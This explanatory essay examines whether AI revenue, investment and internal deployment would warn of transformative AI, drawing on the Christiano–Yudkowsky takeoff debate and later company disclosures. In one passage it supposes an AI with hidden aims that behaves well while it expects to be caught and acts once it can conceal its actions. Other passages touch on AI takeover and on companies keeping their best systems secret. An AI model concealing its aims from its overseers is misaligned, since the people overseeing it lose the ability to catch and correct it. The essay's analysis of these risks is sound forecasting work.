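# Would revenue and investment give warning of transformative AI?

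## What is the disagreement about?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about what the years just before it will look like. Some expect a series of weaker systems that sell well and attract enormous investment, so that anyone who tracked revenue and investment would see transformative AI coming. Others think it could come from a laboratory whose earlier work had earned almost nothing, or from a line of research that most investors had ignored.

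In this dispute, a predecessor system is an earlier, weaker AI system that shares much of its technology with the transformative one. The transition between the two is usually called "takeoff". AI Impacts, a research group, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy gradually, over years, before the most powerful systems exist. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from a modest to an overwhelming effect in a short time, with little economic change beforehand.

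Researchers define a "slow" takeoff in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and called anything from minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which means growth of just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore still be startling to live through, and Alexander reports in a later essay, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, that the researcher Tom Davidson considers the name a mistake for this reason. In Davidson's own model, progress is gradual throughout, but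 AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years.

The argument predates the AI systems it now concerns. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Alexander's retelling, Hanson expected something like the industrial revolution, with each invention helping inventors make the next over decades. Yudkowsky expected the progress from human-like AI to something far beyond it to take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano (2018) defended the gradualist view in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of a thing before they make the thing itself. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long, exasperated commentary on that essay, and the same night he and Christiano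 argued for about two hours in an online chat.

### The claim of September 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) spend a good deal of their discussion misunderstanding each other. At one point, Yudkowsky restated Christiano's view and asked whether he had it right. On that view, the world-ending system (Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI to kill everyone) must sit "squarely in the middle of a class of technologies" that are already earning trillions of dollars and receiving trillions in investment. It must be "a plain and obvious example" of the technology earning those trillions, because a system at the edge of the class could still surprise everybody if somebody invested a billion dollars in that area before anyone else had invested a hundred million.

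Christiano accepted the statement as a prediction, given some workable definition of "a plain and obvious example", and thought the two of them could make it more precise. A few minutes earlier he had declined to endorse a different wording, that some earlier prototype with 90 percent of the technology must have earned a trillion dollars. He had no strong view about shares of technology, but he cared about what the systems could do. He thought that if one prototype could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier some other system could have done the same in a month, and so would have done it first.

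Christiano put spending on AI research and development at roughly $10 billion a year in 2021 and guessed that it would reach something like trillions before transformative AI arrived. Yudkowsky asked why hundreds of billions would not be enough. Christiano agreed that at that level it would already be hard for one project to pull ahead of the rest, though it could still happen. His forecast also depends on how fast spending rises. He said that a jump from $100 billion of research spending in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's position.

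Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky is certain of his view. Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky could imagine the decisive system coming from right in the middle of the gold rush, though he thought that would be a little unlike the history of technology as he knew it. He mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at around 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly died, but he objected most to treating a gradual takeoff as the default.

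Christiano's claim has four components, and each can fail even if the ones before it hold.

1. **Weaker predecessors exist.** Yudkowsky grants this in a thin sense. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. He denies that a predecessor of this kind need have any effect that outsiders would notice.
2. **They earn or attract large sums.** They might not, if their developers keep them in the laboratory or regulators keep them off the market.
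3. **The decisive system belongs to the same class.** The trillions could go into one sort of AI while the decisive prototype sits, as Yudkowsky put it, "off to one side".
4. **The signs come years ahead.** Yudkowsky imagined a company that sells a superhuman translator, makes a great deal of money from it for six months, and is then overtaken by the end of the world. There was a predecessor and it earned money, but the warning lasted half a year.

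Anyone who hopes to use company accounts to foresee transformative AI needs all four claims to hold. A forecaster who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give all four together only about a 41 percent chance. People can also easily argue for one claim and believe they have argued for another. Yudkowsky accused the 2018 essay of this mistake. The essay argued that AI mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it. In his reading, it also assumed, without saying so, that "before" meant five years before, though nothing in the argument ruled out five days.

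### Which money?

"Large sums" could refer to several quantities, and they can move apart.

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | What customers pay. AI companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year | Leaves out AI that a company uses for its own work |
| Research spending | What developers spend on inventing and improving systems | Depends on what a company chooses to call AI research |
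| Capital expenditure | Spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips | Reflects expected demand, which may not arrive |
| Company valuation | What investors think the whole company is worth | Can rise on hope alone |
| Value to users | What the product is worth to the people who use it, whatever they pay | Appears in nobody's accounts |

The 2021 conversation moves between these. Christiano said that by things getting "crazy" before the end he meant hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research, a rush to build chip factories, and speculative valuations that would channel a significant fraction of world output into AI. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant valuations higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's, since both had risen sharply without much effect on housing or steel production. He also asked whether people would invest trillions because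 AI was already making trillions or because they hoped it would. Christiano said it would be largely hope, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too.

Revenue can also understate how useful a technology is. Yudkowsky made this point about Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, when it was new. If several companies sell similar tools, competition can hold their earnings far below what the tools are worth to programmers, even as the tools improve. Flat revenue would then be poor evidence that the technology had stalled.

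Christiano has since suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, because revenue depends on where the boundaries between companies fall. Suppose an AI system does a billion dollars' worth of programming. The developer books a billion dollars of revenue if an outside customer buys the work, but none if it uses the work to build its next model. In either case, somebody pays for the chips and electricity. Christiano thought the difference between the two measures would matter most if large technology companies used most of their AI's output themselves, and if investors, more than customers, drove the market for computing power.

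This seems right, but cost reflects what the spenders believe, and they may be wrong. A data centre is evidence that somebody expects a system to be useful, while revenue from a paying customer is at least some evidence that it is useful now.

### How wide is the class?

A technology class is the family of methods a forecaster groups a system with when counting its revenue and investment. Christiano's claim changes considerably depending on how broad that family is.

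The first reading concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to predict what comes next. On this reading, the decisive system will be a language model or something very close to one, and language models will have earned trillions before it arrives. This forecast is bold, and it is useful because a government could use it to decide which sales to watch. It would be false if the decisive system learned mainly in some other way, such as by playing against itself, as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero did. In 2021, Yudkowsky considered MuZero and the language model GPT-3 different enough that they might lead to general intelligence by different routes.

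A wider class is all deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers that learn from data. It includes GPT-3, MuZero and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The claim is safer with this class because fewer outcomes would contradict it, and a decisive system descended from MuZero would now count in its favour. But if nearly all the revenue in the class had come from language models, tracking that revenue would have taught an observer rather little about MuZero's descendants. Christiano seems to have had roughly this class in mind in 2021, when he described it as "all the same stuff" and doubted that anyone would find an ingredient of general problem-solving that didn't help with the other things people were doing with machine learning.

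If the class is all computing, the claim can hardly fail, because transformative AI will run on computers and the computer industry has long taken in more than a trillion dollars a year. The sign was already there when Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing in 2008, and nobody could tell from it whether transformative AI was five years away or fifty. Yudkowsky joked that this is like looking at AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and objecting that other companies had been investing billions in "Better Software".

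AI Impacts makes a related observation in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a study of whether progress is likely to jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do, or learn to do, about the whole range of human intellectual work. Broad categories, such as scooters, go from nothing to something less often than narrow ones. So someone choosing categories after the fact can find technologies that came from nowhere by drawing the categories narrowly, or find a long commercial run-up by drawing them broadly.

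The dollar figures depend heavily on what is counted. In one ten-minute stretch of the 2021 conversation, Christiano guessed that spending was about $1 billion a year on the relevant technologies, about $10 billion on AI research and development, and about $100 billion on hardware research and development. These were loose guesses, but the largest is a hundred times the smallest. A forecaster therefore has to specify which technologies count before looking at the revenue. When Christiano later discussed AI revenue as evidence, he counted very large, general-purpose deep-learning systems, a class somewhat wider than language models and much narrower than deep learning as a whole.

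### What turns on the answer

Warning time is the interval between a sign that observers could recognise and the arrival of transformative AI. If it is long, much of the work of making AI safe can wait for better information. In a slow takeoff, Alexander argues, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, governments have time to get involved, and not everything has to be right in advance, but by then many companies and states are competing and nobody is in control. In a fast takeoff, the respectable view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and safety researchers must have their methods ready without having tried them on anything similar. Whoever builds the first system also has, for better or worse, far more control over what happens next.

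The disagreement affects what people should work on today. Someone who expects a slow takeoff has reason to build up the capacity to steer governments and companies later, when the technology is easier to see, while someone who expects a fast one has reason to work on the technical problem now. A government that plans to regulate once AI revenue passes some threshold is relying on all four parts of Christiano's claim, perhaps without noticing.

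Relying on a warning sign also means betting that people will respond when it comes, which Yudkowsky doubts. His example in 2021 was Covid, a visible and fairly predictable emergency. As he saw it, regulators kept working slowly, and rich countries that had most of their own vaccine did not rush to build more factories. He expected people to be no better at noticing AI. Late in the discussion, he said there might be some tiny value in Christiano conceding the argument six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but Yudkowsky was not quite sure what he would do with them.

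## Why expect predecessor systems to earn money first?

Christiano's forecast rests on an argument about how people build and fund things, and little of it is specific to neural networks. Christiano set out most of it in 2018 and filled in the rest while arguing with Yudkowsky three years later. Written as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. A slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse version first.
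2. Developers try to make their systems useful, so usefulness is the quality that improves steadily.
3. A system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would be nearly as valuable. It would bring economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
4. People will see this value coming and invest heavily to get it.
5. Heavy investment fills the field with competitors who have already taken the easy gains, so no project can leap far ahead of the others.

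If all five hold, the world-changing system arrives as a modest improvement on systems that already earn a great deal.

Christiano argued that the best AI system in the field does not improve by sudden leaps, because the leading projects already know the tricks that produce them. He agreed that individual projects make such leaps constantly. In one example he discussed with Yudkowsky, a program starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano would be surprised if $X of research produced something worth much more than $X, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it went well. By this rule, a system worth a trillion dollars should have roughly $100 billion of research behind it, and investors rarely spend that much on a technology that has never earned anything.

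Christiano also thought that even if a technology improves smoothly once it exists, a jump can happen when developers build the first version. It therefore matters whether they build it before or after the point at which it would have a very large impact, and he thought they usually build it somewhat before. His example was Codex. He considered its first demonstration almost useless and expected Codex to improve with each doubling in size or year of research. Yudkowsky thought Codex was surprisingly capable when it appeared, given that the next-best coding assistant had not been useful at all.

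### Half the money, six months earlier

The most direct argument about money is based on investors' incentives. In the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano were discussing, Christiano claimed that if a developer can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise $X/2 six months earlier and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because that investor would have had six months of absurd profits. So if the cheaper system would have paid for itself, somebody would already have built it.

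Applied once, the argument gives only six months of warning, so getting years of warning requires applying it repeatedly. If the decisive system costs $64 billion, somebody should have spent $32 billion six months before, $16 billion a year before, and so on back to $1 billion three years before. Each system has to earn back its cost before a better one replaces it. The $1 billion system needs only $1 billion of profit in six months, but it has to earn that with a sixty-fourth of the decisive system's budget and techniques that are three years older. If systems below some price are useless, the sequence goes back no further than that price.

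Christiano made the same argument about military power. If an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on an AI that gave a large but not decisive advantage, and used that AI to take the owner's property.

Yudkowsky replied that the $X/2 argument makes sense only if one has ruled out every kind of threshold. It assumes that an AI's abilities grow in proportion to its training, so that half the training would give an AI that designs machines half as well and gets past half as much bureaucracy. He also doubted that the halfway product exists. In his view, an AI that could transform the world quickly, despite resistance from existing institutions, would be powerful enough to take it over, and its developers would be holding it back by "politely" asking it not to. Christiano's investor needs a system that is both very powerful and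 safe to sell. If developers cannot control such systems, sensible developers will not sell them, and there will be no six months of profits.

The argument also depends on investors noticing the opportunity in time. When Christiano and Yudkowsky continued their debate the following week, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, stock markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company. Yudkowsky had read about those troubles several weeks earlier. Financial markets have many more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter, so if even they react late and abruptly, he saw no reason to expect AI investors to react early and smoothly. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen 1.5 percent since the Friday, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks, but didn't say what he concluded from this. The example seems to be a mild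 problem for him, because a delay of several weeks would use up little of a warning that lasts years, though it would use up a good part of one that lasts six months.

### From similar technology to similar impact

Yudkowsky mainly objects to inferring similar impact from similar technology. A predecessor could have 95 percent of the technology and much less than 95 percent of the impact, or even less than 10 percent. One possible case in which the predecessor exists without the impact is enough to show that the inference is invalid. He stressed that his scenarios were such cases, and that refuting one would not refute his whole view.

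Developers must turn technology into ability, and then somebody must turn ability into effects on the world. Either step can go wrong. Yudkowsky argues that the first can fail because a system built on 19 out of 20 critical insights does not have 95 percent of the final system's intelligence. He asked where to find the paper that had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and, a year before Bitcoin, produced a currency with 10 percent of its transactions. Similarly, 95 percent of the technology for a self-replicating artificial organism produces an organism that does not replicate.

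The second conversion can fail even when ability improves smoothly. An AI with aims its operators would not like would behave well while it could conceal only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions, because it would expect them to catch it, but would act once it could conceal everything. A small gain in ability would then change its behaviour completely. Yudkowsky's commercial example was a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations, which he called economically almost worthless. He thought GPT-3 had few applications for a similar reason, because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". Christiano replied that being dumb limited GPT-3 much more than failing to cover every case did. If he was right, each improvement should make such a system a little more useful, even before it can handle the last one percent of cases.

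Yudkowsky also asked which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10 percent of Amazon's market value. This is a weaker objection, because one firm can take most of a market even when its rivals have nearly the same technology, and Christiano's forecast is about what a whole industry earns. Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their most advanced technology. The Amazon example is also about ideas, while Christiano's considered position was about what earlier systems could do. The concealment and self-driving examples are stronger objections because they start from what systems can do, as Christiano's own version of the claim does.

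### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky bases an argument about intelligence itself on chimpanzees. As he put it, they have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment. No other primate drives a car, even with ten times the human accident rate, and no chimpanzee has got even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. Traits that evolution selects for improve gradually, but other traits can change abruptly, just as product features that engineers ignore can change abruptly from one model to the next. AI developers will work on usefulness directly, so he expected it to improve much more steadily than it did between chimpanzees and humans.

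Christiano added that his explanation limits how strongly the human jump can support a rival theory, on which intelligence is jumpy by nature. Let *p* be the probability that evolution, which was not selecting directly for usefulness, would produce a sudden jump in it even if intelligence improves smoothly whenever somebody works on it directly. The rival theory can give the human jump a probability of at most 1, so seeing the jump can multiply the odds in favour of that theory by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one half, odds of 1 to 4 can rise only to 1 to 2. If *p* is one twentieth, they can rise to 5 to 1. Christiano evidently thought his explanation likely enough to keep the effect small. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward pieces of data often deserve a low prior probability, which would allow a large effect.

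Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be enough to open up a huge range of new tasks. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans still produced brains that could later build nuclear power stations, without separate selection for chemistry or metallurgy. The fact that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do all these tasks does not make the change any larger.

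Christiano thought AI developers would reach this kind of generality earlier than evolution did, and in a weaker form. If being able to learn anything is so useful, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it, and the first systems to have it will be weak in other ways. In 2018 he suspected that people could already build an AI that would keep learning without limit, and that nobody had done so because it would be too slow to matter.

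Yudkowsky found much of this plausible as a claim about technology, but objected that it does not provide a period of several years in which a general but modest AI transforms the economy. The first general AI might write code as well as Codex, do exact arithmetic and read its own program, none of which early humans could do. Its developers, excited by the result, might also give it a hundred times as much computing power.

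He did grant that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, is somewhat smoother than evolution. He thought this was more true of large stacks of transformers, the kind of network in GPT-3, than of systems like MuZero. The more the decisive system resembles GPT-3, the less we can learn from the chimpanzees. Christiano's explanation seems to me a good reason to discount the chimpanzee example, but it depends on an estimate of *p*, which neither man could measure.

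### A chain reaction

To Christiano's remark that AI mediocre at improving itself would precede AI that was great at it, Yudkowsky answered with nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases neutrons that may split others. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in this generation. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one starting neutron leads to a total of

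1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons, counting itself. For *k* = 0.9 the total is 10, for 0.99 it is 100, and for 0.999 it is 1,000. At *k* = 1 the sum has no limit, and above 1 each generation is larger than the last.

In a toy model of AI research, human researchers supply the initial improvements, and each improvement, whether found by humans or AI, leads AI to find *k* more on average. At *k* = 0.5, each human idea yields an average of two improvements in total. This corresponds to Christiano's proposed milestone of an AI that makes humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress.

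The table uses invented rates for a smooth rise in *k*. In the third column, *k* rises by a constant 0.01 a year. In the fourth, it rises at that rate when it is 0.9 and then faster in proportion to output, as it might if the improvements also helped researchers raise *k*.

| *k* | Total output per starting neutron | Time left until *k* = 1, steady rise | Time left until *k* = 1, rise speeds up with output |
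| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5 years | 15 months |
| 0.98 | 50 | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 year | 18 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5 weeks | 4 hours |

Neither column contains a jump, but a continuous process can still have a sudden phase. With the steady rise, output takes five years to go from 10 to 20, and then goes from 100 to infinity in the last year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is hardly higher than the point a millimetre away.

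How much warning revenue gives depends on the output at which customers start paying. If they start paying at an output of 20, the table shows five years of warning, or 15 months with the feedback. If the product is worthless below 1,000, the warning is five weeks, or four hours with the feedback. Christiano can accept every number in the table and still expect a long warning, provided AI becomes worth buying while *k* is well below 1.

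An observer who could measure *k* would do better than one who watched output. In the steady case, 1 − *k* falls in a straight line towards zero, so the observer could extend the line to find the date. But when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed measuring AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what to put on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing power a given task needs each year, or how much results or revenue improve at fixed spending. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to know but saw no obvious connection between it and anything important.

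The analogy also depends on how long each generation lasts. At *k* = 1.001, a reaction takes about 693 generations to double. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but if a generation of AI improvement means a month of training and testing, doubling would take nearly 58 years. Growth just above the threshold is therefore slow when each generation takes that long. For a sudden takeoff, AI must improve itself in very short cycles, or *k* must go from below 1 to well above it in one step.

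One of Yudkowsky's scenarios has roughly that second form. An AI helps with a dozen experiments inside a company. Its successor works on its own design and produces something substantially better at the job, and the excited developers give it ten times as much computing time. Whether they could do this depends on how much they had held in reserve. In the crowded field Christiano expects, the leading developers already spend nearly everything they can raise, so multiplying the budget by ten overnight is hard. The premises about investment therefore limit how far *k* can jump.

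### A day or a month

Christiano's more general answer to the sudden-takeoff story was that a system able to improve itself to overwhelming power in a month would come years before one that needed only a day, and so would reach that power first. By the same reasoning, a system that needed a year would come earlier still. AI should therefore take over the work of improving AI when it is about as fast as human researchers. A system that doubled its abilities in a year would already have overtaken the humans, so he saw no reason to expect the change only once AI could double them in ten seconds.

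He pictured total progress as a human contribution plus an AI contribution that grows faster. Suppose humans contribute 1 unit a year, while AI contributes 0.01 at first and doubles its contribution annually. After six years AI contributes 0.64, and total annual progress has risen by only 62 percent. AI overtakes humans the next year, and by year nine the annual total is nearly four times what it was in year six. Outsiders might well call that sudden, but somebody who looked at the AI contribution separately would have seen it coming, because it had doubled every year.

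Progress would speed up after that. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of research, then doubling it again in perhaps six months, and again in three. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together fit into two years. So even the gradual scenario leaves rather little time once AI is doing much of the research, and a long warning has to come mostly from the period before.

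Yudkowsky did not accept that "as fast as the humans" describes a real moment. He asked when our ancestors' intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. By his account, humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being just able to build AI, a very short time by evolutionary standards. He thought this meant an AI would become mediocre at improving itself only a month, or possibly an hour, before it became great at it. The inference is loose because it applies a ratio from biology to an industry. Christiano's comparison had a similar weakness. He thought human culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, but he gave no measurement of either.

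The reply about a day and a month fails if no system exists that could do the job in a month. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be the first to have something the others lacked, perhaps the real core of general intelligence or a multiplication factor above 1. A predecessor without it would make almost no progress by itself, however long it ran. Christiano called these models of progress "bonkers" and offered to bet against them. Returning to the question later with colleagues, he asked why a self-contained population of AIs should make roughly no progress and then suddenly make very rapid progress. He said that one can measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human help, and he expected that score to rise continuously like any other.

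He named two conditions under which he would be wrong. He agreed that AI's ability to improve AI would develop extremely fast if it developed the way AlphaZero's game-playing did, though he thought such jumps become much rarer as a technology grows into an important industry. He also considered a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started.

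### The premise in dispute

Yudkowsky accepts that something slightly worse usually comes first. He also expects the decisive AI to come from people who set out to build general AI, so he largely agrees with Christiano about what developers are aiming for. Their dispute depends on whether a slightly worse system would be nearly as valuable. If it would, early systems make profits, which attract investors until the field is crowded. If it would not, people may still invest heavily on hope alone, but without profits to guide their choice, few of them might pick the decisive kind of AI.

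The record of other technologies favours Christiano. AI Impacts says that large jumps in progress are extremely rare across all technologies, and it has found no convincing argument that they are more likely in AI, though it treats the question as open. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned this kind of evidence during the discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. An algorithm unlike current methods might be able to do scientific reasoning at a human level without enormous computing power. Bensinger said that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he was confused about what the usually low impact of innovations has to do with it.

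A base rate is still a useful starting point. If inventors have very rarely stumbled on something of that kind, we should doubt that AI researchers are about to unless there is specific evidence that intelligence is different. Human evolution is such evidence, but it is a single case, and Christiano has a decent explanation for it. His premise therefore probably holds for the long period in which AI assists human researchers. It is much less certain for the final period, when a small gain in ability could let AI continue the research without them.

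## Could capable predecessor systems exist without showing in revenue?

Even if Christiano is right that a system slightly worse than the decisive one would be nearly as valuable, that value won't appear as revenue until someone sells the system. Yudkowsky thought this might not happen in time, because regulators could keep the product off the market, the system might still be a laboratory prototype, or its developer might be using it privately.

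### Regulators and slow customers

Vaccines were Yudkowsky's main example. By 2021 researchers could design one in about a day, and he thought most of the remaining delay came from getting permission to sell it, which took years. If approval takes three years, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day shortens the whole process by less than 0.1 percent. He saw the same problem with AlphaFold 2, which was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape but had hardly affected the world outside research.

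He gave a similar example in which the company that ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would very likely be common by then, so the question was whether the company could send its improvements to cars already on the road.

Yudkowsky also thought the economy rewards only ideas clever enough to get past the rules. An inventor would have gained nothing by making e-gold, an early digital currency, 10 percent better, because e-gold was already illegal. To gain anything, the inventor had to come up with Bitcoin. If AI works like this, its abilities could rise smoothly while its revenue stays near zero and then jumps.

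Christiano answered that AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and the many other things that go into a data centre. Some governments might not let anyone build them, but he thought it improbable that every government would refuse. Yudkowsky pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and said that regulators everywhere make almost exactly the same mistakes.

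Christiano also argued that a few technology companies could adopt AI for their own work and spend enormous sums on it, even without a willing government and whatever happened in medicine or housing. Google was already about 1 percent of the US economy, he said, and in his scenario Google and its peers would be more like 10 to 20 percent. That share would have been worth between $2 trillion and $5 trillion in 2021, when the US economy produced about $23 trillion. He also thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year if companies redirected their existing technology research budgets.

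This seems mostly right, partly because Yudkowsky's argument was about world output. A trillion dollars was about 1 percent of world output in 2021, so AI could earn that much while regulation kept overall growth close to its usual rate. Yudkowsky expected any jumps in income to come from lightly regulated products such as Codex or AI companions. He could imagine companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years.

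Still, Christiano said his main update from the conversation was about these barriers. As he now understood it, Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. Christiano had generally used earnings to judge whether an AI system was a big deal, so this removed many of the bets they might have made. The barriers also make weak sales in a heavily regulated industry poor evidence against a capable system.

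Regulatory barriers don't make a system much harder to see, though. A developer who wants permission to sell a driving or medical system has to show regulators what it does, usually well before it earns any revenue.

### From the laboratory to the customer

Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be a research prototype. He argued that turning a prototype into a product takes so long that prototypes will be much more advanced than anything on the market. The decisive system's makers would see obvious commercial uses for it just as everything started to go wrong, but they would not have had time to sell anything.

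Christiano did not believe in this "weird powerful prototype" and wanted a precedent for a prototype that went straight from doing nothing to doing something important. He argued that if the world could end out of nowhere like that, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. Yudkowsky first compared the prototype to an electrical device that starts working once somebody plugs it in, but immediately withdrew this as a bad analogy.

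Whether progress looks sudden depends partly on which systems one compares. When Yudkowsky called Codex a big advance on the previous coding assistant, he specified that he meant the last one anybody had deployed, excluding earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, apart from jumps caused by fairly arbitrary decisions about when to release something. Both descriptions can fit the same history. If a laboratory improves its system by 10 percent a month but releases it only once a year, the staff see twelve small improvements, while customers see each release as about three times as good as the last.

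The wait between developing AI software and releasing it has been months. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, say that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI also kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders think competition has since made companies release models fairly quickly after training and testing them.

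Even a system's developers may not know how commercially valuable it is. ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it. An investor who read the lab's internal documents a month earlier might therefore have learned a lot about the model but little about its future sales.

### Keeping the best systems inside

A developer can also get value from a system without selling it to outside customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Developers often give their own staff versions with fewer safeguards, and may let an internal system write experimental code or start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the world's most advanced AI systems will be deployed first inside the companies developing them.

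Christiano's point about Google only partly answers this, because AI that a company uses internally shows up in its costs, and perhaps in the profits from its other products, but not in AI revenue.

In 2026, outsiders learned a lot about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, while it was unreleased. Buck and Anders report that Anthropic published evaluation results one month after it began using the model internally, when it had no plans to release the model. Anthropic also gave access to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR evaluated an early version in March and added it to the public chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May. It estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

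Companies' disclosures about their own research are harder to check. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. AI use had presumably not fallen, so the two figures may measure different things. Even if AI writes most of the code, people could still be making nearly all the important decisions.

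Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, is closer to what forecasters want to know. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, and outsiders learned of this the following month. One obvious weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects but people could have done them just as quickly, research has not sped up.

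OpenAI had publicly aimed to build an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Here too, what outsiders knew came from the company that built the system, when it chose to tell them.

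### How far ahead are the insiders?

Buck and Anders tried to estimate how useful access to a company's private information is. They asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to Buck, a well-connected outside researcher, as a job at a frontier AI company. They settled on about 2.5 months, which was roughly the median view of the company staff they had asked, though they hadn't run a proper survey.

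This measures information that helps make AI go well, not how far ahead internal models are. They thought the most important private information concerned safety training and how companies behave. They also used as their reference point someone who already hears rumours and talks regularly to people at AI companies, so an ordinary investor or official would probably be further behind.

They expect the advantage to shrink while companies compete closely, and then perhaps to grow. A company that pulls ahead because its AI is speeding up its research has less need to release its best model. A constant delay would also hide more as progress accelerates. If outsiders are always three months behind and some measure of ability doubles every year, the best internal system scores about 19 percent higher than the best one they know about. If the measure doubles every month, the internal system scores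 eight times as high.

A company could try to hide the whole process. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it at least plausible that companies would want secrecy if automating AI research produced extremely powerful systems within a few months. It also lists reasons secrecy might fail: training might require interactions with many customers, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and employees become more likely to leak as the stakes and the number of people involved grow. The first reason is particularly relevant to revenue, because a company that needs customers to improve its best model has to keep selling something close to it.

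Governments have begun asking for information that the market does not supply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, and New York's RAISE Act also covers internal use. The California summaries are confidential, so state officials might get a warning that investors do not. According to Kwon and Casper, neither law defines "extensive" internal use or provides for independent verification. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. A proposed US federal law would let regulators request code and model weights, but regulators would have to know which company to investigate, and enforcement would begin only when a system was released externally.

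### Data centres, chips and electricity

A system with no customers still needs computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes data centres and chips as the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Investigators might also look for hiring, payments for rented chips, and people willing to talk.

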